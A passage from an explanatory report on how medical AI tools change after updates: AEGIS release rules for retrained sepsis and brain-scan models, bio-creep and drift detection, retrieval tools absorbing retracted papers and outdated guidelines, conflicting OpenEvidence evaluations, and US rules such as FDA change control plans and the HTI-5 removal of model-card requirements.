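| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

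Comparing each candidate with the original version prevented most of the loss in the first simulation, but in the second it let the model lose much of what it had gained. Requiring each candidate to pass a comparison with every approved version worked well in both.

These results come from simulated patients, and the protection depends on conditions staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the candidates better than the current version at some times and worse at others, the strictest rule gave an average sensitivity of about 0.69, compared with 0.71 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that the statistical guarantees against bio-creep require data that stay similar over time. But retraining often helps. In a simulation where candidates learned from increasing amounts of data, sensitivity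 rose from 0.574 to about 0.95 under every rule that allowed updates.

### AEGIS and its four decisions

In *AEGIS* (October 2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues describe a system that makes these release decisions by fixed rules. They designed it for manufacturers, partly to help them document updates under a predetermined change control plan. It has three modules. The first sorts the data into a training set, a fixed test set that the model never trains on, and the newest batch of patients, which later joins the training set. The second calculates accuracy, differences between groups of patients, and changes in the data. The third decides what to do with each candidate.

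In the sepsis demonstration, AEGIS rejects a candidate if its sensitivity on the fixed test set is below 0.65. It sends the candidate to clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version. If the candidate passes those checks but between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have changed, AEGIS gives it conditional approval, which means release with extra monitoring. Otherwise AEGIS approves it.

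A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on the newest patients or if more than 90% of the inputs have changed. AEGIS can therefore approve a new model while warning that the current one may be unsafe.

The researchers ran eleven assessments with public intensive care records, using 4,067 patients as the fixed test set. They numbered the versions from 0.

| Version | Newest data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inputs changed | Decision |
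|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first model) | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0% | Approve |
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 41% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 3% | Approve |
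| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

Version 7 passed both minimum levels for sensitivity and went to review only because its sensitivity was 0.021 lower than version 0's. That difference amounts to seven or eight patients, if sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training data (8.8%). When the researchers redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, AEGIS reached the same decision only 59% of the time. Version 0 is also a lenient reference, because later versions had improved on it. Compared with version 5, the last one with full approval, sensitivity fell by 0.051.

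AEGIS approved version 8 even though it was slightly worse than version 7. Under the rules listed in the paper, it should also have gone to review. Afdideh and colleagues mention a "gold-standard deferral" attached to the alarm, which seems to mean that AEGIS sets aside the comparison with version 0 when the alarm goes off. This relaxed a safety check just when the incoming data looked most abnormal, although there is some logic in replacing a failing model quickly.

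Version 9 received full approval despite a large increase in false alarms. For every 1,000 patients, it would catch about nine more septic patients than version 0 but raise about 131 false alarms instead of 61. The 0.015 tolerance applied only to sensitivity, so specificity could fall to 0.60 without triggering a review. Nobody would have asked the nurses on a ward whether they welcomed this trade-off or found it unmanageable.

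The rejected version 10 missed more than half of the septic patients, but its AUROC was 0.912, only slightly below the first version's 0.922. The corrupted data had left the ranking of patients almost intact but made the threshold far too high. A vendor that checked only the AUROC could have released this model.

Rejecting version 10 also left the corrupted records in the training set. In this demonstration, new records join the training set even if AEGIS rejects the model, so the corrupted ones made up 51% of the data for any later version. The researchers attribute version 7's drop to records from the second hospital that had stayed in the training set. A vendor that blocks a bad model also needs to remove the data that produced it.

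### Losses in a test with brain scans

A second test of AEGIS used more natural changes and a model that outlines brain tumors on scans. The score measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's, and 1.0 is a perfect match. The fixed test set contained scans taken after treatment, and from version 7 onward the training data also included scans taken before surgery. Version 7 scored 0.742, and the next five versions scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. AEGIS rejected all five because the rule for this test didn't allow a lower score than the last approved version's.

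Meanwhile, scores on new scans taken before surgery rose from 0.892 for version 7 to 0.931 for version 11. This pattern resembles catastrophic forgetting, which *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes as an update making a model worse at cases it previously handled well. A vendor that tested only on recent patients would have seen scores improve overall, with a small dip at version 9.

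Afdideh and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the rule had allowed a loss of up to 0.019. If every version had been compared with version 7, only version 8 would have passed. But if each approved version had become the new reference, all five would have passed, and the total loss would have been 0.044. Bio-creep can therefore happen with real scans, even when the tolerance looks modest.

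### What the drift detector can miss

AEGIS checks for drift by comparing the newest patients with earlier ones on 34 inputs, such as heart rate or temperature. For each input, a statistical test checks whether the spread of values differs by more than chance would explain. The drift score is the share of inputs that differ this much, and a score of 0.30 triggers conditional approval.

The first six sepsis assessments used ordinary data from one hospital, but the researchers designed the last five to trigger particular decisions. Those five show that the software follows its rules, but not that it finds problems nobody planned. Afdideh and colleagues therefore also tested the detector on real differences between two hospitals. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from the hospital whose data the detector already had and 100 from the other.

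| Patients in batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Average score for the other hospital | Batches from the other hospital that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from the familiar hospital reached the threshold of 0.30, so there were no false alarms. But with batches of 100 patients, the detector also missed every batch from the other hospital, even though its scores separated the two hospitals perfectly. Small batches produce fewer significant differences, so 0.30 is too high for them. Someone who understood this could lower the threshold or combine several batches. A small hospital that kept the original setting might be reassured by "no drift detected" when its batches were too small for that threshold.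 At ten intensive care patients a week, it would need almost a year to collect 500.

The detector also can't show whether the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Guan and colleagues distinguish a change in the patients, such as a younger population with the same diseases, from a change in how patients' features relate to their labels, as when new guidelines alter a diagnosis. AEGIS's drift score covers only the first kind. If early treatment made correct alarms look false, or if doctors copied the model's mistakes into the records, heart rates and lab values could look the same as before and the drift score could stay at zero. Guan and colleagues assume that experts have already checked the labels, so AEGIS offers little protection against either problem.

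The sepsis model was only a demonstration. It used measurements from each patient's whole intensive care stay, including how long the stay lasted, which nobody knows when an early warning would be useful. Its sensitivity of 0.723 therefore doesn't show that it could warn anyone in time.

### Who could set the thresholds

Afdideh and colleagues describe all their thresholds as illustrative. They took the minimum sensitivity of 0.65 from published reviews of sepsis prediction. For a real product, they call for a formal analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A small clinic is unlikely to have anyone who could do one. It also can't run AEGIS on a vendor's model without access to the candidate versions.

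Clinicians can still make some of the decisions. If the vendor presents an update in terms of patients and alarms, a nurse manager can judge whether detecting nine more septic patients justifies 70 more false alarms without understanding drift scores. A tolerance of 0.015 is harder to apply locally. It corresponds to about five septic patients in the AEGIS test set but only half a patient at a hospital with 33 cases, so the comparison has to use pooled data.

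The vendor usually has that data, and its interests may differ from the clinic's. Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturers have sometimes changed medical products mainly to raise sales or hold off competitors. A vendor that chooses its own tolerance and reference version can approve almost any change by making it in small enough steps. A clinic with no technical staff can still ask which earlier versions the vendor compares each update with, and whether the test set's labels date from before doctors began seeing the alerts.

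## How tools that fetch new literature take in errors

OpenEvidence, the best-known medical tool that uses retrieval, searches published research to answer clinicians' questions and lists its sources. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in the medical journal JAMA, reports that more than 950,000 American clinicians asked the tool 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, a third of them about treatment. The study did not measure how many answers were right, and three of its authors work for the company.

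### From a new paper to an answer

The vendor collects papers and guidelines. Software then splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes this as the most common setup. The lists form the index. When a user asks a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and gives a language model the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model writes an answer from these passages and adds citations.

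Errors can enter at every step. Journals usually announce a retraction (the formal withdrawal of a paper) in a separate notice, so software that only adds new papers will keep the retracted one. When the software splits a document into passages, it can put a dose in one passage and the warning about which patients must not have it in the next, and the model may receive only the first. The software ranks passages by how well they match the question, not by whether they are true or current. Unless the vendor adds other rules, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) can rank above a large clinical trial, and an outdated guideline can rank above its replacement because the two often share most of their wording. The model may also misread the passages or cite a source that doesn't support what it wrote.

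Adding one document can also push another out of the answer. Suppose a tool gives the model the three passages most similar to a question, and these come from a guideline, a review and a trial, with similarity scores of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.84. If a new preprint scores 0.88, the trial drops to fourth and the model no longer receives it, although it is still in the index.

Version pinning keeps a tool on a named model version until the user agrees to change it. It does not prevent any of this, because the documents the tool fetches can still change. A clinic that wanted the same answers every month would also need the vendor to freeze the document collection, and those answers would gradually go out of date.

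### Retracted papers

Language models are poor at recognizing retracted papers on their own. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Each model wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. In a test with 34,070 articles that were still valid, the models wrongly classified only 28 as retracted. A retrieval tool therefore needs to check papers against a current list of retractions before passing them to the model.

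Many tools seem to miss retractions. In the summer of 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which specialize in research, did not do so for any paper. The researchers suggest that several such tools rely on databases that are not kept in sync with sources like PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

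Getting all five answers right is a strict standard, and how often a tool includes a retracted paper in an overview without a warning matters more to a clinic. Microsoft Copilot included 2 of the 15 papers this way, and SciSpace included 8. Students who use these free tools for coursework could see the same papers, though the study did not look at schools. OpenEvidence, which the researchers analyzed separately, did well on overviews but poorly when they asked it directly about retractions. A nurse who doubts a source should therefore check the journal's website instead of asking the tool.

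A tool can also avoid retracted papers because it fails to find them. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 53 times and DeepSeek once. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have used less retracted work because it identified fewer of the papers, rather than because it screened out retractions.

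A vendor's starting collection may include retracted papers without any notice of the retraction. Gracia (2026) estimated in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Gracia co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, and an AI model did nearly all the checking in the study. Still, anyone building an index from such a collection would have to add the retraction notices separately.

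### A disease that does not exist

Even obviously fake papers can enter these systems. In early 2024, a team in Sweden published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", a disease they had made up, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The papers referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, so a human reader would have noticed the joke. Yet according to Futurism, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity all presented the disease as real. ChatGPT described it to the journal *Nature* as probably made up, then described it as real a few days later.

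A false paper about an invented disease can easily mislead a chatbot, because hardly any other documents mention the disease. A fake trial of a common blood pressure drug would be one among thousands of real papers. The chatbots may also have learned about bixonimania in training, so this was not a clean test of retrieval. But a false paper written by a language model would probably contain fewer jokes, which would make it harder to spot. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* cites a researcher's observation that chatbots make more errors when a text looks as if a doctor wrote it.

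Leaving out preprints would not have fully solved the problem. Three researchers in India cited the fake preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Until the journal retracted the paper, a tool limited to peer-reviewed work could have picked up the disease from it.

### Old and new guidance side by side

A tool that finds the right document can still answer incorrectly if it also finds a wrong one. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed, and tested two OpenAI models with and without search tools. For GPT-5, one search tool raised accuracy on current guidance from 80% to 85%, but the other lowered it to 77%. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only about one point in either direction. In one failure the researchers examined, the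 model had found the right guideline, but a web search had added other documents that may have conflicted with it.

Dates and labels can greatly help models identify which version of a text applies. Gracia showed five models the original and officially corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as original or corrected, the larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the question easy, but a vendor could add the same information to every passage in an index.

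This matters to charities that advise people on their rights. For example, the French text of a directive on the working time of truck and bus drivers originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, while the corrected text requires two. An adviser who relied on the original might tell a driver that the employer no longer had to keep last year's records. Opening the citation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the original is an official document that is still online. Gracia found at least 124 such errors copied on the web, 91% of them on sites the EU doesn't run. The study did not test any charity's assistant, so it is unclear how often such assistants give wrong answers of this kind.

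Two current guidelines sometimes disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) describes this problem for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). An ordinary retrieval tool returns the passage that best matches the question and doesn't mention the disagreement. The paper proposes attaching a register of known conflicts to the passages, so the tool can present both positions and name their sources. Someone would also have to keep that register up to date.

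### Citations that do not support the answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists. The paper cites an earlier evaluation, SourceCheckup, which found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported by their sources, even when the model used retrieval.

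Training a model to give correct answers doesn't necessarily make it cite well. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians judged 300 cited claims, half from a model trained only to answer correctly and half from one also trained to cite faithfully. They found no support for 30% of the first model's claims and 5% of the second's. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious claims, so these are not typical error rates.

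The hardest claims to judge needed a small inference. One answer stated that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no change in dose. eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower numbers mean worse function. The source said only that the drug was "not recommended if eGFR < 30". Physicians accepted 82% of inferences like this one. The inference is probably safe at 72, but the same reasoning at 40 could miss a lower dose limit that appears elsewhere in the guideline.

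### One dosing question before and after a revision

Doctors already use these tools to look up doses. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a center for research and education, gives a drug dose as an example of what he would look up in OpenEvidence.

Suppose a clinic nurse asks a tool for the maximum daily dose of a drug for an adult with an eGFR of 40. (The drug and its guidelines are made up.) The 2021 guideline allows 2,000 mg for anyone with an eGFR of 30 or more, and the tool gives that answer. A 2026 revision keeps this limit for an eGFR of 45 or more but lowers it to 1,000 mg between 30 and 44, and advises doctors not to start new patients in the lower range on the drug. The nurse asks again after the revision.

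| New answer | Guideline cited | Wanted change or fault? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg, and do not start new patients | 2026 | Wanted change | The revision reached the index and the model used all of it |
| 1,000 mg | 2026 | Fault | The warning was in another passage, or the model left it out |
| 2,000 mg | 2021 | Fault | The revision is missing from the index or ranks too low |
| 2,000 mg | 2026 | Fault | The model used the limit for healthier kidneys |
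| 1,000 to 2,000 mg | Both | Fault | The model blended the two guidelines |

The third answer may look the most reassuring because it hasn't changed. A nurse who only compared new answers with old ones would accept it, and would report the correct answer as a problem because it differs from the old one. When a guideline changes, somebody has to update the expected answer too.

To tell a wanted change from a fault, the nurse should get the revised guideline directly from its publisher, not through the tool, and write down the limits for eGFRs of 40 and 80. The tool's answer should change only for the patient with an eGFR of 40. The nurse can then open each citation, check its year, find the sentence that gives the dose, and read the surrounding paragraphs for exclusions. If the answer for an eGFR of 80 has changed, the nurse should look for a newly cited source. A pharmacist or prescriber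 can settle any doubt about the dose.

A chatbot's answers also vary by chance, so the nurse should ask each question more than once. When Labenbacher and colleagues repeated their questions, the second answer got a different rating 3% of the time for ChatGPT 4 and 25% of the time for Consensus.

The most common fault is probably an incomplete answer. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,709 changes to medical recommendations, including 152 to doses or schedules, and gave 14 models the old recommendations and evidence from the new guidelines. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98% of the changes and gave a clinically correct answer for 92%, but its answer included the whole change only 78% of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gave incomplete answers for 41% of the changes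 but kept outdated advice for only 6%.

Some omissions are harmless, but two clinicians who reviewed 300 of the answers judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain kinds, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The test also supplied the new guidance directly, whereas a real tool might not find it.

One remedy is to instruct the model to prefer newer evidence. When Zeng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, answers that mixed old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed. In the clinic's example, the instruction might prevent a blended dose but probably wouldn't restore the missing warning about new patients.

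### When nobody refreshes the documents

A vendor could keep new errors out by never updating the tool's collection, but the tool would then keep giving advice that experts have replaced. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a research system that answers questions from clinical guidelines issued by the British body NICE. The researchers obtained their copy of the guidelines on July 16, 2025. If a clinic used that copy now, the tool would miss every later revision, though its citations would still lead to genuine guidelines.

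*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from thyroid cancer. A 2024 version of an American guideline had no explicit instruction on immediate treatment for one group of patients, so a doctor relying on it might have waited for scan results. The first 2025 version added that immediate radiation or drug treatment may be best if the disease is invasive or progressing quickly. The paper warns that outdated advice can be harder to spot when a model supports it with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline.

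The model's own knowledge won't reliably fill the gap. In another test on their 721 questions, Guan, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5 without search chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time. Models' accuracy also declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, instead of dropping at the date when their training data ended.

For guidelines, failing to refresh is probably a greater danger than taking in errors, since a tool can't reliably give a new dose limit it has never received. But a clinic loses little if a preprint takes a few months to enter the index, and the delay gives other researchers time to find mistakes. A vendor could therefore add revised guidelines promptly, preprints slowly or not at all, and retraction notices every day.

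### Conflicting evaluations of OpenEvidence

Independent testing could help a clinic choose a literature tool, but the two largest comparisons reached opposite conclusions. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, first used standard test questions. A reviewer of the later journal version saw "fundamental flaws" in the design (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The team then added 100 real clinical questions, graded by doctors, and the general models still outperformed the clinical tools. Soon afterwards, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence, a clinical tool.

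| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng, Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from an institution's version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who graded | 12, at one institution | 149, across 36 states |
| How they graded | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| Result | General models did better | OpenEvidence did better |

Each type of tool did better on questions from its own users, who may ask the kinds of things it handles well. That can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also did better when Feng, Patel and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a public test. Vishwanath and colleagues found the opposite on HealthBench, but they used AI models to grade the answers. In the study by Feng, Patel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favorably than the doctors did.

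There are also concerns about conflicts of interest in both studies. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence says Vishwanath's team wanted access to its software to build a competing product, while the team says it disclosed its relevant interests. In the study that OpenEvidence won, the company ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation.

In a smaller study, *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and rated 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Results from searches in the United States matched management guidelines better, so a clinic elsewhere should check whose guideline the tool cites.

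None of these studies followed the same questions through a guideline revision, so they don't show whether the tool updates its answers correctly. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng, Patel and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by its date, June 15, 2026. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company introduced three new models that September. The answers a clinic gets from OpenEvidence now may therefore come from a different model and different documents than the answers the doctors graded.

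## What the law requires of vendors and users after an update

A vendor that replaces a model may need a regulator's permission first, or may not have to explain the change to its customers. In the United States, this depends mainly on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. Device makers have duties before and after they change a product. Makers of other predictive models in electronic health records have had to disclose facts about those models since January 2025, but that duty ends on December 28, 2026. No product regulator oversees chatbots for schools and charities. European law uses different categories and gives duties to users as well as makers, though the main duties don't apply yet.

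### Which software the FDA regulates

American law counts software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To be exempt, the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, for example a patient's diagnoses or a published guideline. It must advise a health professional, so a symptom checker for patients doesn't qualify. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

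The last condition is the hardest for predictive models to meet. A nurse who gets a sepsis score based on 66 inputs can't easily work out why it is high, especially when the patient may need antibiotics within the hour. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) therefore listed an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device. A January 2026 revision relaxed other parts of the guidance. For instance, the FDA no longer plans to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if it meets the other conditions. But the FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device.

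FDA guidance describes the agency's view of the law and isn't binding. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for years without FDA authorization, while Prenosis applied for authorization of its Sepsis ImmunoScore and received it in 2024. Two sepsis scores can therefore look alike on a nurse's screen when only one of their makers is accountable to the FDA for updates.

An update may also end a tool's exemption, for example if the vendor adds heart-monitor signals to a readmission score or opens a clinicians' advice tool to patients. The vendor is the first to judge whether the exemption still applies, and the clinic may never hear of that judgment.

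No federal agency authorizes essay chatbots or housing assistants before they go on sale, or reviews their updates. Privacy laws limit what vendors can do with students' data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. In November 2024, for example, it resolved a case against Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, over claims about what the scanners could detect, in a settlement that gave some schools the option to cancel their contracts. This kind of action does little for a teacher whose chatbot has started giving vaguer comments, because the vendor probably never promised how specific they would be.

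### How a change control plan works

The FDA normally has to review a significant change to a device before the maker can sell the changed version. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review the change in advance. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans for all kinds of devices. The FDA's current guidance on plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a version from December 2024.

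A plan has three parts, which FDA staff explained to manufacturers in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). The table applies each part to a hypothetical sepsis device.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach | Retrain once a year with the same inputs. Sensitivity must be at least 80% and PPV at least 15% |
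| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | Train on records from 40 hospitals, have clinicians check the labels, test on patients the model has never seen, and tell customers before release |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol reduces the risks | Retraining may suit current patients better, but past alerts may have distorted the labels, so the test set includes patients from before the alerts began |

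Suppose the maker followed the protocol and the first retrained version has a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of 16%. The maker can release that version without going back to the FDA. It only has to document the change and its analysis in its quality system, the internal procedures that device makers must keep. If sensitivity falls to 78% in the next year's version, the plan doesn't cover that version. The maker then has to assess it under the ordinary rules, which would usually mean a new submission to the FDA. The same happens if the maker adds a blood test that the plan didn't mention, even if accuracy improves.

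AEGIS, the system of release rules for retrained models, could help a maker document such decisions, but the maker would still have to set limits that the FDA accepts. Those limits normally apply to pooled test data, so a version with 82% sensitivity across 40 hospitals could have 70% at one of them and still meet them. In its guidance, the FDA does ask makers to state whether a change will go to every customer or differ between sites, so a plan can include local fine-tuning with tests for each site.

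Two requirements protect against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many updates. First, the impact assessment must explain why the changed device will remain as safe and effective as the unchanged version. The second applies to the 510(k), the FDA's most common route to market, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device had a PCCP, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. A maker therefore can't let a product decline through updates and then use the weakened version as the standard for its successor. Within a single plan, though, the protection depends on which comparisons the protocol includes.

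A PCCP is optional and only covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Makers can release smaller changes without a plan or FDA review, as long as they assess and document them, so a clinic can't assume that the FDA has examined the version it is running just because the device is authorized. A significant change outside the plan requires a new submission, in which the maker has to establish the plan again.

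### What users hear about a planned change

The FDA's staff advise makers to refer to the plan, where appropriate, in the device's labeling, meaning the instructions and other information that come with it. The guidance recommends telling users that the device has an authorized plan and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people should use it. After a change, the maker should revise the labeling to describe what changed, how the device now performs and how users will learn of the update. A version history would be one way to do this.

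These are recommendations, and a clinic could still miss the change if the notice goes to whoever signed the contract. The 2022 law goes a little further by letting the FDA require that a plan include notification if the device doesn't work as intended. But neither the law nor the guidance gives users a general right to refuse an update or test it first.

In the earlier example, a clinic's call list shrank by a third over a weekend. If the score were a device with a PCCP, the clinic would naturally check the device's labeling. The labeling might show that the vendor had raised the PPV by giving up some sensitivity, but not which patients had dropped off the list.

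### Why the FDA rarely hears about gradual decline

In the United States, post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence on a product after it goes on sale, depends heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. A manufacturer that fixes software to reduce a risk to health usually has to report the correction within 10 working days.

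Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused within 10 working days. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices and school nurses' offices are exempt, although they can report voluntarily. As a result, many small organizations have few obligations under these rules, and the FDA learns little from them.

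Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, reviewed the 943 adverse events recorded in this system for 823 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. A few products accounted for most of the reports, which means many devices must have had none. Such a low number could mean that the devices are very safe, but we would also expect it if users can't recognize the failures that matter most in a predictive model.

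A sepsis device might miss 40 of every 100 septic patients when new and 50 after a few years. Nurses and doctors see each missed patient separately, and each resembles the patients the device missed from the start. Nobody can tell which ten misses are the extra ones, and the device hasn't stopped working, so nobody has a particular event to report. A manufacturer that tracked sensitivity over time could detect the decline, and might then have to treat it as a malfunction, but the reporting rules don't require manufacturers to calculate sensitivity every year. Babic and colleagues argue more generally that the FDA's database suits faults in individual devices better than changes in the patients or data a model is used on.

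The FDA has recognized the gap. On September 30, 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer evaluation and who should supply the data. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The agency stressed that the request set no new requirements, and none seems to have followed so far.

Regulators are still collecting advice. In June 2026, leaders of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported that the health sector wanted help evaluating AI tools and governing their use (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). By October the FDA was considering frameworks for devices with generative AI, and the American Hospital Association sent it recommendations (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*).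 These consultations don't mean that anyone is now monitoring a hospital's devices for drift.

### The disclosure rule for health record models

Models outside device regulation came under a federal certification program for EHR software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which published the hospital survey figures under the name ASTP, runs the program. It is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. The proposed HTI-5 rule in the Federal Register (2025) cites 2021 survey data showing that 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified EHR. ONC could therefore reach nearly every hospital, including small ones, by setting conditions for a few vendors.

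It used that power in January 2024 with a rule called HTI-1, which added "predictive decision support interventions" to the program. These include sepsis alerts, readmission scores and similar models that learn relationships from data. Vendors had to give users 31 facts, known as source attributes or, informally, an AI model card, about each predictive model they supplied as part of the certified software. They had to provide this information by December 31, 2024, in plain language that users could reach directly or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). The requirement took effect on January 1, 2025 (ONC, *HTI-1 Key Dates*, 2023).

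The attributes described the model's output, its intended use and the uses its developer warned against. They also covered who had developed and paid for it, what data it had learned from, whether it used demographic or social information, and how accurate it was. For other attributes, the vendor had to describe how often it updated the model, how it monitored the model's validity over time, and how it corrected problems. It also had to review the attributes and keep them up to date.

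The second part of HTI-1, on risk management, required vendors to analyze the risks of their predictive models, including poor validity, unfairness and threats to safety, take steps to reduce them, and publish a summary of how they did so. A hospital that ignored every model card could still benefit if these requirements led the vendor to find a fault.

Even at its best, HTI-1 did not guarantee that anybody had tested a model at a particular hospital. Vendors could mark certain attributes on a model's card as unavailable, including the results of outside validation and tests on local data. The duty to provide a card covered only models that the EHR vendor supplied itself, so a hospital that bought an AI tool from another company might get no card. This gap was growing, since most hospitals with generative AI now have tools from third parties. The cards also contained only averages or general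 descriptions, so someone at the hospital still had to compare them with what happened on its wards.

The card was probably useful to a small hospital mainly because it supplied the questions. A quality manager might not have thought to ask how often the vendor retrained the model, or whether the training data included rural patients. With the card, the manager could find an answer or see that the vendor had none.

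### What HTI-5 removes

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove both the source attributes and the risk management requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says the parts on AI take effect on the earlier date. The requirement to supply model cards will then have lasted just under two years.

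Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, says the change makes three deletions. Vendors will no longer have to build and maintain screens showing the source attributes. They will no longer have to routinely review the attributes and their own risk management practices. Certification will no longer include checks on how vendors manage a model's risks, including how they monitor drift. The other decision support rules stay in the program in a shorter form.

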